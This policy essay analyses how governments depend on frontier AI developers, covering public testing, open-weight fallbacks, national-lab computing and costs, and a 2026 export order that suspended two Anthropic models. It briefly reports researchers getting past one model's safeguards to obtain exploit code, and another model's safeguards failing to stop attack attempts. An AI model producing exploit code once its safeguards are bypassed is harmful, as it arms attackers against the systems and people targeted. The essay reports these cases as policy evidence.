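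A government that had done this work before February 2026 could have replaced Claude faster, because its teams would have had tests ready to run on the new models. It would also have had better evidence on whether Claude was reliable enough for autonomous weapons.

The federal testing centre, CAISI, already does some of this. *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* (Mahmood, 2026), a paper for the America First Policy Institute, points out that no statute authorises the centre and that it lacks proper funding. A new administration could therefore close it or change its purpose without asking Congress.

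Sitaraman and Pascal, whose plan for "public AI" includes government-built models as well as utility rules, stress the need for public employees who understand the technology. They blame decades of contracting out for a dependence on expensive consultants and for failures such as the launch of the Affordable Care Act website. They think people who can build AI systems can also judge what contractors are selling. In a line-by-line reply, the supercomputing specialist Glenn Lockwood objects that building a government website takes very different skills from building leading AI. That is a good objection to a plan for training frontier models, but it is weaker against a plan for testing them, because an evaluator needs to know the government's task well and doesn't need to have trained a model of that size.

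### Running open-weight models on government machines

In *A retired general's warning*, retired major general Robert Dees (2026) objects that the Pentagon rents AI systems while companies control their training and development, which gives those companies an effective veto. He calls for strong open-source models that the United States and its closest allies can audit, modify and use without outside limits. The government might develop them itself, work with trusted research institutions, or commission open-weight models for defence.

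With open weights, the Pentagon could keep one version for as long as it liked, train it further on military data, and remove refusals that interfered with lawful work. The right to audit would be less useful. Engineers can test a model much more thoroughly when they have the weights, but to look for poisoning they would also need the training data, which developers of open-weight models often don't release.

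Dees supports his case with the line "We build our own ships." But private shipyards build the US Navy's ships, following the Navy's designs or specifications and subject to its inspection. The comparison therefore better supports making the government a demanding customer than making it a developer. The goals of open models and allied control are also in tension, because China can download any model an American developer publishes. The Pentagon could avoid this problem by buying a copy of an unpublished model with full rights to modify it, if a developer would sell one.

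Running an open-weight model requires expensive hardware, even though the weights are often free. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights. At one byte each, they take up 2.8 terabytes, more than the fast memory of a typical server with eight AI processors. Each running copy therefore needs two or three of these servers, or roughly $1 million of equipment, and a department with millions of users would need many copies.

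The other drawback of open models is that they perform worse on some tasks. Grogan wrote in March that they had caught up with commercial models for most tasks. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) summarises a joint British and American government assessment that found the open model Kimi K3 far behind in hacking. On a simulated corporate network with 32 steps to complete, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the leading American models reached 28.5. Kimi K3 finished once in ten attempts, and the strongest closed models finished six or seven times. In a separate test with 41 recent software flaws, the most capable closed models took full control in about 20 cases and Kimi K3 in none.

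The testers had switched off some of the closed models' safeguards, so ordinary customers would see a smaller gap. But an intelligence agency might well negotiate the same access, and it would then see the full gap. Kimi K3 also did clearly better than earlier open-weight models. The government could use an open-weight model every day for routine work such as summarising, not only as a fallback.

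The strongest open-weight models are now Chinese, which is awkward for an American agency. Running one on a sealed network would stop it from sending data to China, but wouldn't undo any poisoning of its training data. American companies, including OpenAI, also publish open-weight models. But a developer that makes its money by selling access has little reason to publish its best model, so a government that wants a good American open-weight model may have to pay for it.

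### The national laboratories and the Genesis Mission

The United States already has laboratories that could adapt or train such models. At 16 of the Department of Energy's 17 national laboratories, the government owns the site and equipment, and a contractor employs the staff. The contractor may be a university, a non-profit organisation, a company or a group of them. The University of Chicago, for example, runs Argonne National Laboratory through a company it set up for the purpose. This arrangement grew out of the Manhattan Project, which needed university scientists and industrial engineers quickly and couldn't easily hire them all as civil servants.

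President Trump launched the Genesis Mission in November 2025 with the aim of using AI to double the productivity of American science within a decade. The Department of Energy's *The Energy Department is Delivering on President Trump's Genesis Mission* (2026) reports 297 research projects at 369 institutions in the first year, and $2.5 billion in AI tools and computing from partners.

In October the Department of Energy gave $159 million to 12 Genesis Mission projects, including a simulation of a fusion device, a larger database of RNA structures and microchips for extreme environments, according to its *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026). Hardly any of the mission is an attempt to build a public rival to Claude or ChatGPT. The parts closest to public AI infrastructure are a cloud service for scientific data and models, and a consortium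 to develop AI models for science. Both were funded in an earlier $320 million round, described in insideHPC's *DOE Awards $320M for Genesis Mission, AI for Science* (2025).

The laboratories are very good at running large computers. In November 2025 they had the three fastest in the world, according to the House Science Committee's *An Overview of the Department of Energy's Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026). Their first Genesis machine, Lux, went into service in less than a year. It ranked 14th on the TOP500 list and is one of two machines in a $1 billion deal with the chipmaker AMD (Roach, 2026, *AMD grabs over 40% of new TOP500 list for supercomputers*). The ranking measures high-precision arithmetic for scientific simulation, and many companies don't enter their AI clusters, so a high place doesn't show that a laboratory could match a frontier developer. The NNSA, the agency in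 charge of nuclear weapons, has announced two more computers at Los Alamos (NNSA, 2026). The most ambitious plan is for an AI centre at Argonne (Smith, 2026, *Argonne Seeks Industry Input on National AI Supercomputing Center*).

| Computer | Laboratory | Private partners | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lux | Oak Ridge | AMD | Running |
| Mission and Vision | Los Alamos | Hewlett Packard Enterprise, Nvidia | Announced |
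| AI centre with 100,000 processors | Argonne | Nvidia, with mostly private finance | Argonne was asking industry for advice in July 2026 |

If private investors finance most of the Argonne centre, they will presumably want a return, perhaps in computing time. The government would then have to share a machine that many people would regard as its own.

Companies also supply many of the models. Nvidia, AMD, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were among the partners that had pledged $2.4 billion in AI tools and compute credits to the Energy Department's Genesis Mission by October (Wilkinson (2026), in *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission*). The department was accepting help from Anthropic while the Pentagon was removing Anthropic's products. Credits cost the donor little when its machines would otherwise be idle, and they get thousands of scientists used to its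 tools. A laboratory that comes to rely on these tools has the same renewal problem as any other customer.

An earlier programme, the National AI Research Resource, gives researchers computing and data. Sitaraman and Pascal criticised it as too small and, because it depends on private companies, not truly public. Genesis is larger, but by their standard it would not be truly public either. Lockwood thinks that standard is wrong. The laboratories have bought from contractors for decades, and he argues that their success shows the government needn't own every layer to do useful science. He is right about science, but a military that fears a supplier might refuse to serve it has strong reason to care whether a laboratory holds its own model weights or uses a partner's credits.

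Public money for the mission is less secure than the announcements suggest. The Department of Energy's *Artificial Intelligence and Quantum FY 2027 Congressional Justification* asks for $1.2 billion for a new office that would oversee Genesis and support several AI supercomputers at Argonne and Oak Ridge. Congress gave that office nothing for 2026, and the House spending bill for 2027 also left it unfunded. The same bill would give the department's Office of Science $8.53 billion, $1.39 billion more than the president requested, so the House wasn't trying to save money on research.

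Part of the disagreement is over what AI would displace. The president's request would cut the department's biological and environmental research from $854 million to $396 million. IFP's *Picking the right challenges for Genesis Mission* found that most of the mission's money so far had come from the department's regular budget. According to Zhang's *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (2026), Darío Gil, the under secretary who leads Genesis, rejects reports that his office is diverting research funds. But he acknowledges in Axios' *Meet the official quietly leading Trump's science and tech push* (2026) that the mission needs more money from Congress and a bipartisan law to survive political change.

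### What frontier training costs

Training frontier models would need far more than Genesis has. By one estimate, a cluster of 100,000 AI processors costs $3 billion to $5 billion, or $30,000 to $50,000 per installed processor. A one-gigawatt site costs about $40 billion. These figures are roughly consistent. If each processor draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling and networking, a gigawatt can power about 700,000 of them, which would cost $35 billion at $50,000 each.

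| Item | Cost | Equivalent in $200 million contracts |
|---|---|---|
| One of the Pentagon's 2025 model contracts, at its ceiling | $200 million over two years | 1 |
| Request for the Energy Department's AI and quantum office, 2027 | $1.2 billion | 6 |
| Cluster of 100,000 processors | $3 billion to $5 billion | 15 to 25 |
| Office of Science, whole budget for 2026 | $8.25 billion | 41 |
| One-gigawatt site | About $40 billion | 200 |

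The comparison isn't quite fair, because a contract buys only the use of a model, while the site could train new ones and serve millions of people. But the site's cost also recurs. Processors keep working for years, but each new generation does more calculations with the same electricity. A site has a fixed power supply, so one full of old processors gets less and less done compared with a rival that has replaced them. The yearly cost is roughly:

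equipment cost ÷ equipment life + building cost ÷ building life + electricity

Suppose $30 billion of the $40 billion goes on equipment that stays useful for five years, and $10 billion on buildings and power connections that last twenty. Spread over those lifetimes, the equipment costs $6 billion a year and the buildings and connections cost $0.5 billion. Electricity for a full gigawatt, at $70 a megawatt-hour, adds about $0.6 billion a year. The total is $7.1 billion a year, excluding staff pay. That is about 70 times the most the Pentagon could spend in a year under one of its model contracts, and most of the Office of Science's budget.

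This only replaces the site with another of the same size. Woodward and Rogoyski, drawing on a 2024 study led by the research group Epoch AI, say the cost of training leading models grows by a factor of 2 to 3.5 each year. Grogan estimates the cost of individual OpenAI models: about $43,000 for GPT-2 in 2019, $60 million to $100 million for GPT-4 in 2023, and about $500 million for GPT-4.5 in early 2025. If costs kept growing at Woodward and Rogoyski's rate, a leading model in early 2027 would cost between $2 billion and $6 billion to train.

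Grogan doesn't think costs have to grow like this. GPT-5 needed less of the initial, most expensive training than GPT-4.5 did, and the Chinese company DeepSeek reported spending under $6 million on a model that matched one of OpenAI's. But DeepSeek's figure is misleading as a budget because it covers the computing time for training and leaves out the failed experiments, the staff and the purchase of the machines. A state could save a lot by copying published methods, but it would then be following the frontier. That is a reasonable aim for a laboratory, but it defeats the purpose of a frontier project.

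The government has far less computing capacity than the AI industry. *Genesis Mission* (Myshatyn, 2026) puts the total power use of the Energy Department's supercomputers at about 230 megawatts. Amazon has agreed to supply Anthropic alone with up to 5,000 megawatts. According to Tech Policy Press' *Trump's $293 Million Bet to Supercharge Science Faces Spending Headwinds*, Gil has been particularly vocal about this gap and says the country has no time to spare.

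### Pay and hiring

A frontier project would also need to recruit people who already have well-paid jobs. Mahmood reports that federal pay in 2025 was legally capped at $195,200 for ordinary employees and $250,600 for the most senior, including bonuses. The median software engineer at an AI company earns more than $500,000. New officials may also have to sell most of their shares in technology companies, a large sacrifice for someone who expects those shares to rise. Hiring is slow, although agencies are allowed to skip many of the usual steps for AI jobs until 2028.

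Sitaraman and Pascal expect public service to attract "a more affordable mission-driven staff". Lockwood calls this "patently absurd" for AI. He believes in the mission himself, but says the government will keep losing talent until it offers competitive pay, a clear purpose and a workplace that supports its best people.

Some evidence suggests that people want to serve in government. The US Tech Force, which places technologists in federal agencies for one or two years, drew more than 35,000 expressions of interest in its first month for about 1,000 places. Mahmood proposes adding a reserve whose members could keep their company jobs and work for the government for up to 130 days a year. These schemes suit testing and procurement, where a few good people can improve many decisions, although a part-time tester employed by an AI developer would have a conflict of interest. They suit frontier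 training much less, because a team that changes every year or two keeps losing what it has learned. The Department of Energy hopes to prepare 100,000 science and technology professionals over ten years, but few of them will have trained a frontier model.

A contractor-operated laboratory can pay more than the government pay scale allows, because its staff work for the contractor. Paying 1,000 researchers an average of $2 million each would cost $2 billion a year, well under a third of the yearly cost of the illustrative site. Politics would be a bigger obstacle than money, because the department reviews the salaries it reimburses, and Congress would have to tolerate hundreds of researchers earning eight times as much as the secretary of energy.

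### An allied project

Governments could share these costs by training models with allies. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes a US-led partnership between allied governments and companies that would train frontier models at heavily guarded sites. It would start with an agreement on a pilot project, expand if the pilot went well, and later absorb the remaining private projects. Agreements with adversaries might follow. Countries would join partly to get access to advanced chips. Belfield argues that a joint project could be more legitimate, secure and peaceful than one run by a technology company or a single state.

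The proposal assumes that bigger training runs will keep producing better models. By 2030, in the projection that Belfield uses, a run could need 2 × 10²⁹ calculations, 10,000 times as many as GPT-4, and a site that draws 5 gigawatts. Myshatyn credits the Energy Department's supercomputers with just over 4 × 10²¹ calculations a second at their least precise setting. If they could all work together on one model and sustain 40 per cent of that speed, the time needed would be:

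2 × 10²⁹ ÷ (0.4 × 4 × 10²¹) ≈ 1.25 × 10⁸ seconds, or about four years

Four years is optimistic because much of the training would need more precise, slower arithmetic. The laboratories also could not do any other work during that time.

Belfield expected such runs to cost hundreds of billions of dollars, more than almost any company could afford. Two years later this part of the argument looks weaker, because Anthropic's fundraising in November 2026 showed that a developer can still raise very large sums without governments. The case for a partnership now has to rest on security and legitimacy.

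Sharing a project would also mean sharing control. If Germany and Japan each paid a tenth of the cost and insisted on a ban on autonomous weapons, the Pentagon would be free of a company's limits but would have to negotiate the same question with two governments, which it couldn't replace with another supplier. The existing precedent is much smaller. In June the Energy Department and Japan began a $1 billion research effort on subjects such as automated laboratories, quantum information and fusion, according to the Potomac Officers Club.

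Speed is a problem for any public project of this size. In 2024 Elon Musk's company xAI said it had built a cluster of 100,000 processors in 122 days. Argonne's plan for the same number was still at the stage of asking for advice in July 2026. The government can move faster than its reputation suggests when it buys a finished design, as it did with Lux, but Lux is far smaller. An allied project would probably be slower still, because several parliaments would have to approve the budget.

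Duplication is another problem. Lockwood says that competing head-on with the largest AI companies is "not tractable, full stop", and that training parallel models makes no sense at this cost. If a public model only did what Claude or Gemini already does, taxpayers would be paying a second time for something they could buy, so it would have to offer something that customers don't pay companies for. Sitaraman and Pascal suggest that it could help the government discover dangerous abilities first. They would rather public employees made such discoveries than company employees, because public employees are accountable to the public. But this works only if the public project is ahead of the companies. A government that is behind would learn more by placing inspectors inside the leading developers.

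Belfield's plan would eventually end the duplication by absorbing the private projects, but this would concentrate power in a single project, as taking over every developer would.

### Political direction

Public AI also changes who can influence a model. Sitaraman and Pascal argue that it would free national security from the whims of powerful private citizens. Lockwood finds this naive in a country where rich people pay for election campaigns. A president could pressure a government laboratory more easily than a company with other customers.

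Mahmood supports the Trump administration and worries that a later one would impose its own ideas about diversity on the government's AI bodies. Democrats could worry in the same way about the Pentagon's current demand for "model objectivity". If the state trains the model that officials use to draft benefit decisions or answer questions about the law, every new administration will be tempted to adjust it. With a commercial model, officials can at least compare its answers with a competitor's.

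Sitaraman and Pascal concede that the US government has abused people's rights, including by surveilling civil rights leaders. They want strict privacy rules and independent oversight for public AI. Lockwood sensibly asks why these rules should apply only to public systems, since Congress could pass them for both public and private ones. Having a contractor run a laboratory gives its scientists a little independence from the White House, but the department writes the contract and decides whether to renew it.

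### What a state can own now

The US government could start taking over the data and tests immediately. The work would take a few hundred capable people a few years, and it would be useful whichever company's model the government used. The next priority is enough secure computing to run an open-weight model for routine work and as a fallback. A state can own these machines, but none of the government projects described here would end its reliance on Nvidia or AMD for the processors.

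A national laboratory is a sensible place to adapt open-weight models to classified data and to train specialised ones. It should probably also train a modest general model from time to time, even if few people would use it, because the government would then employ people who know how developers train such models. These people would be useful in negotiations and inspections, and hard to find quickly in an emergency.

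Frontier training may be possible for the US government. At $7 billion a year, the illustrative site would cost less than 1 per cent of the proposed defence budget for 2027. But Congress would have to pay for years before it saw a competitive model, and then pay more for each new generation. Congress has so far declined to give $1.2 billion to the office that is supposed to run the Genesis Mission.

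## Governments that have no frontier developer

When the Pentagon disagreed with Anthropic, both sides could go to an American court, and Congress could have settled the matter with a law. A ministry in Berlin or Nairobi has neither option. It buys from a foreign company under that company's usage policy, and a foreign government can forbid the sale regardless of the contract.

Most of the arrangements open to Washington are therefore unavailable to these governments. A German priority order has no legal force in San Francisco. The European Union can set rules for models sold in Europe, but it can't make a developer keep selling there. Buying a minority share wouldn't help, because shareholders can't vote to break US law. A government could seize a developer's local subsidiary, but it would mostly get offices and sales staff. These governments can still rent a model, run a licensed or open-weight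 copy, or build their own. Exporting a licensed copy from the United States may require Washington's permission. In effect, the US government holds some of the residual control rights even though it isn't a party to the contract.

### The order of 12 June 2026

Anthropic released two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on 9 June. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that they share one underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small number of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity. Amazon researchers then found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. They got it to identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit the flaw.

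*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) recounts the two sides' disagreement about what happened next. David Sacks said the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic had refused. Anthropic said the technique exposed only a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find.

On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring a licence to export or transfer either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", as quoted in NewsTimes' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The requirement covered Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. The Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* reports Lutnick's stated fear that military intelligence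 services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, but the order imposed the same licence requirement for Canada and Britain as for China.

Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone, including Americans. The programmer Willison (2026) ran a script that sent Fable 5 a short message every minute. The script stopped getting answers at 9:59 p.m., less than five hours after the letter arrived.

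| Date | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Released to the public | Released to selected partners |
| 12 June | Licence required for all foreign persons; Anthropic withdraws it worldwide | Same |
| 26 June | Still withdrawn | No licence needed for listed organisations and their foreign staff, or for Anthropic's foreign staff |
| 30 June | Commerce lifts the controls | Commerce lifts the controls |
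| 1 July | Available again worldwide | Available to a set of US organisations, with talks continuing about foreign partners |

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) confirms the dates and terms of the first two letters. Fox Business's *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes Lutnick's announcement that "the controls in the June 12 letter are withdrawn".

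The partial exemption did little for allies. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) reports that the approved organisations were all American. The European Union had just been offered Mythos after weeks of negotiation and lost it within days. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that in the 26 June letter Lutnick also reserved the right to change the approved list "at any time".

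Foreign customers eventually regained access to a slightly different product. Working with the US government, Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases but also blocks harmless programming requests more often than before. A Japanese software company had to accept that trade-off, although its government had no part in the talks.

The suspension probably did little damage to most customers. Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days, and Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that its other models were unaffected, so most customers could return to whatever they had used the week before. Woodward and Rogoyski write that businesses stopped in the middle of tasks, which is believable, but few organisations can have rebuilt their work around a model in three days. Cyber defenders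 who had Mythos 5 were worse off, because no public model matched it. The case is strong evidence of how quickly and widely Washington can act, but it gives little indication of how much harm a long interruption would do.

### Whether using a model is an export

The Commerce Department relied on a 2018 law that allows interim controls on emerging technologies, and on a rule about items that might reach foreign military intelligence. It had never treated access to a running model as an export. Mayer Brown notes that in advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department had not treated customers' use of software over the internet as an export. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought the department lacked this power.

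Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds an argument from the rules on software. Programmers write source code, and a computer runs a translated version called object code. Under these rules, giving object code to a foreigner in the United States doesn't count as an export, even though a skilled engineer can laboriously reconstruct something like the source code from it. By the same reasoning, letting a foreigner read a model's answers shouldn't count as exporting the model just because a rival could use the answers for distillation.

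Rozenshtein raises a theory that might help the government, which is that some of the answers might themselves be controlled technology, for example if they contained information needed to build a cyber weapon. But the letter required a licence for the models, not for dangerous answers, and most of what people ask Fable 5 has nothing to do with weapons.

A customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June. The department withdrew the controls a week later, far sooner than a court was likely to decide the case. The order's doubtful legal basis should give other governments little comfort, because officials can issue an order, get the changes they want and withdraw it before any judge rules. They also didn't need wide agreement within the government. The official in charge of export controls told a House committee in July that other agencies hadn't reviewed the order and didn't have to, according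 to S&P Global (2026).

### Why the contracts gave no remedy

Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* put the risk of a government order on the customer. Anthropic may suspend access if it reasonably believes that the law prohibits the service, and it accepts no liability for the consequences. A separate clause generally limits damages to the fees from the previous 12 months and excludes the cost of buying a substitute.

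Suppose a tax office pays €2 million a year for Claude, and a suspension forces it to spend €5 million on an emergency replacement. It can claim nothing for the suspension. Even without the suspension clause, it couldn't recover the €5 million, and it could claim at most €2 million for any other losses.

European customers sign with an Irish subsidiary, under Irish law, and take disputes to an arbitrator in Dublin. This protects them less than it seems to, because the arbitrator would apply the same clauses and the subsidiary's service depends on its American parent, which has to obey the Commerce Department.

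A large government could probably negotiate better terms, such as a refund of prepaid fees and help with moving to another supplier. It might also ask for advance notice, but Anthropic had none to pass on in June. The usual remedy for hold-up is to pay the supplier more, but that wouldn't have worked because Anthropic already wanted to serve its foreign customers and wasn't allowed to.

### The precedent of GPS

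GPS is an earlier case of other countries depending on an American service that Washington could switch off. Until 2000 the United States deliberately made the civilian signal less accurate, and it kept the ability to deny the service in a crisis. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that the possibility of denial alone was enough to make others build alternatives. Europe created Galileo, China created BeiDou and Russia restored its own GLONASS system, together spending tens of billions of dollars.

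Woodward and Rogoyski think promises of access are even less credible for AI, because the developers are private companies with duties to shareholders and creditors. But the developers' commercial interests could also make access more secure. GPS is free, so the United States loses no sales by denying it. AI developers earn a growing share of their revenue abroad, so they have good reason to lobby against restrictions, and Anthropic got the controls lifted in under three weeks.

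Galileo, Europe's satellite navigation system, is a better example of why allies might want their own frontier models than of their ability to build them. The European Commission proposed the system in 1999, and it began offering services in 2016. Europe could wait that long because the task of finding a position on a map changes little over decades, and satellites last for many years. A European rival to Claude that took even three years to build would be several generations behind when it launched.

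### What national programmes have bought

The United States and China control about nine-tenths of the world's computing power for frontier AI and developed all 50 of the top-ranked foundation models, according to an index by the think tank CNAS that Woodward and Rogoyski use. About 70 per cent of the national AI projects the index tracks have at least one foreign partner, and four-fifths of those partners are American. The United Arab Emirates and Japan account for more than two-thirds of the investment that governments have disclosed, so "sovereign AI" programmes in most other countries are still small.

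| Place | What it has bought or planned | What it still needs from abroad |
|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | Falcon open-weight models; a framework for a 5-gigawatt campus; about $148 billion invested at home and abroad since early 2024 | American chips, much of the hardware expertise, and US export approval |
| European Union | A plan to mobilise €200 billion, including "gigafactories" with about 100,000 processors each | Processors |
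| India | Sarvam's models for Indian languages, used in health and education; a new supercomputer | American chips, and Emirati money for the supercomputer |
| Japan | Selected domestic models and computing capacity as a fallback | Components from global supply chains |
| United Kingdom | £2 billion to expand public computing twentyfold by 2030; an open-weight national model planned for late 2026 | Frontier models and chips |

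The United Arab Emirates had to accept American export conditions and limits on technological cooperation with China. In return, it got closer to the frontier than money alone would have brought it, but it also gave Washington another way to pressure the country.

Europe plans four or five gigafactories. Even five would have fewer processors in total than one American site, xAI's Colossus 2, which already has about 550,000, according to Woodward and Rogoyski.

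European industry pays roughly twice the American price for electricity, but power costs much less than the computing cluster it runs. A site with 100,000 processors draws about 150 megawatts. At $70 a megawatt-hour, the power costs about $90 million a year, so doubling the price adds another $90 million. The cluster costs $3 billion to $5 billion, or $600 million to $1 billion a year over five years. Europe's dependence on imported processors is a bigger problem than its electricity prices.

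The CNAS index concludes that building national data centres to escape American cloud companies mostly moves a country's dependence to another layer of American technology. That is true, but a cutoff at that layer takes effect much more slowly. If the US government stops chip sales to France, the chips already in French data centres keep working for years, whereas a French ministry's cloud service can stop the same evening if Washington orders the American provider to cut it off.

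This is the best argument for the European Commission's June 2026 proposal to keep US cloud companies out of the most sensitive public contracts. A European operator would be much harder for the US government to compel. It would also be less exposed to the CLOUD Act, a 2018 law that lets American authorities demand data that American providers hold abroad.

But the proposal wouldn't have kept Fable 5 running. Customers who used it through the large cloud platforms lost it too, because the order applied to Anthropic. The proposal might even limit which models a ministry can use. When Anthropic restored Fable 5, it named the Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds. A ministry that couldn't use any of them would have to persuade Anthropic to license a copy to a European host, or choose an open-weight model. A Commission proposal has no legal force until the European Parliament and the member governments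 agree on a text, which commonly takes more than a year, so ministries buying AI in late 2026 couldn't plan on its protection.

### Training and inference

A country has sovereignty over training if it can produce new frontier models without a foreign government's permission, and sovereignty over inference if it can keep running a model on machines under its own law. Woodward and Rogoyski consider sovereignty over training unrealistic for any state except the United States and China, and an illustrative cost of $7 billion a year for one site, before staff, strongly supports that view. They estimate that sovereignty over inference would cost tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars.

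Training a model to match an older one is much cheaper. Better methods alone halve the computing needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, cost an estimated $60 million to $100 million to train. Three years at that rate would divide the cost by about 23, to roughly $3 million to $4 million, though a first attempt would also need skilled staff and some failed experiments. Most small countries would do better to download an open-weight model and adapt it to their own language. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that this costs less than $10 million.

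An older model is good enough for much of network defense, such as sorting through logs, deciding which software updates are urgent and reviewing code. It is least useful for finding unknown flaws before an attacker with a newer model does. Sovereignty over inference would therefore have kept most government services running in June, but it wouldn't have replaced Mythos 5.

### Options and their costs

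How much a government should spend on protection depends partly on whether the June order was an aberration. The Trump administration reversed it within weeks, but on 26 June OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners at the US government's request. The Biden administration had also tried to restrict access. Its January 2025 rule put the weights of the most advanced closed models under export control and sorted countries into three tiers, with preferential treatment for only 18 close allies. Trump withdrew the rule that May, before its main obligations took effect. Administrations of both parties have wanted to decide which countries could have advanced AI, so it would be unwise to assume that a later one won't.

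| Option | Approximate cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Guaranteed access | Mostly political concessions | Washington can break its promise |
| Local inference | Tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars | Still needs a good model to run |
| Stored open weights | Very little for storage; $2 million to $3 million for each set of machines that runs a very large model | No guarantee of later versions |
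| Pooled regional project | $3 billion to $5 billion for a cluster the size of a gigafactory's, shared among its members | Members have to agree on who gets priority |
| Testing staff | Tens of millions of dollars a year | Gives no right to a supply |

**Guaranteed access** is the only option that would preserve use of the best models. Woodward and Rogoyski want allies to negotiate published criteria for restrictions, consultation beforehand, exemptions for allies and some form of remedy. A government would need promises from both Washington and Anthropic, because a promise from one wouldn't stop the other from restricting access, which Anthropic could do by enforcing its usage policy. Some countries have leverage. The Netherlands is home to ASML, which leads the world in the machines used to make advanced chips, but threatening to withhold them would hurt the Dutch too. Kenya has no comparable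 leverage and would probably have to negotiate as part of a group.

Local inference and stored weights work best together, because a government that stores the weights without buying the machines cannot run the model itself. If it relied on a hosting company for its open-weight model, it could lose the service much as it lost Fable 5. Moonshot AI recommends running Kimi K3 on groups of 64 or more processors, although it can fit on fewer. At $30,000 to $50,000 for each installed processor, a group of 64 costs about $2 million to $3 million, and ten groups cost about $20 million to $30 million.

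**A pooled project** makes sense for countries that can't afford enough processors on their own. If ten countries split the cost of a 100,000-processor cluster equally, each would pay $300 million to $500 million. They would need to agree in advance who gets priority on it in an emergency, because a large cyberattack could hit several of them on the same day.

**Testing staff** help a government choose a fallback model and assess its capabilities. Britain's AI Security Institute helped Anthropic test Fable 5's safeguards before release, but British users still lost the model along with everyone else. Even so, testers are probably the best first investment for a small state, because it will need them whichever model it ends up with.

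Woodward and Rogoyski also recommend using two independent suppliers, preferably from different producing countries, plus an open-weight fallback. In June a second American supplier would have been enough, because the order covered only Anthropic's models. A second American supplier would not help if Washington restricted all the leading developers. China is the only other country that produces models near the frontier.

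### Chinese models as a fallback

The June order gave China's developers a good sales argument. CEPA's *Mythos Danger False Alarm* says that European and Asian customers were looking for less erratic suppliers, and Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* expects some countries to turn to Chinese AI for the same reason. But customers did not abandon American models in large numbers, and Anthropic's revenue reached $17 billion in the quarter after the order. That total doesn't show whether foreign governments switched, and they change suppliers slowly.

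Kimi K3 is good enough for much routine government work, but it was far behind the leading American models in the British and American hacking tests. The gap is narrowing, and on one set of tests Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent, compared with 24 per cent for the best earlier open-weight model. Its safeguards also failed to stop it from attempting attacks. This may be useful to defenders who want to simulate an attack on their own network, but it is equally useful to criminals, who can download the same weights.

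Beijing could stop future releases. China has regulated the release of AI models since 2023, and Compliance Week argues that only a few additions to those rules would let it control which models leave the country. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* imagines a Chinese company openly publishing a model that finds unknown software flaws as well as Mythos does. If criminals then used it against Chinese banks, Beijing would have an obvious reason to keep the next such model in China.

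Washington might also restrict the use of Chinese models. After reports in July that it was considering this, 179 founders and companies wrote to the administration in protest. Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta and others published a statement two days later, arguing that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' and that relying on a few closed ones creates single points of failure. OpenAI and Anthropic were arguing the opposite in Washington that week, according to Woodward and Rogoyski. Both companies have a commercial interest in weaker competition from free models, and Nvidia has one in selling chips to anyone who runs them.

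A US restriction could affect other countries through their agreements with Washington. The Emirates accepted limits on working with China in return for American chips, and a government in that position might risk its chip supply by adopting a Chinese model. The founders' letter proposes a sensible distinction between a service that a Chinese company operates and published weights that a country runs on its own machines. Beijing can cut off or monitor the service but not the weights, although the risk of poisoned training data remains. Washington hasn't promised to treat the two differently.

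Neither government can delete a copy that a third country has already downloaded and can run without outside help. It therefore makes sense for such a country to save each strong open-weight model when it is released, including those from American developers and France's Mistral, and to test it before it is needed. If the country waits until the next order, the download may be gone too.
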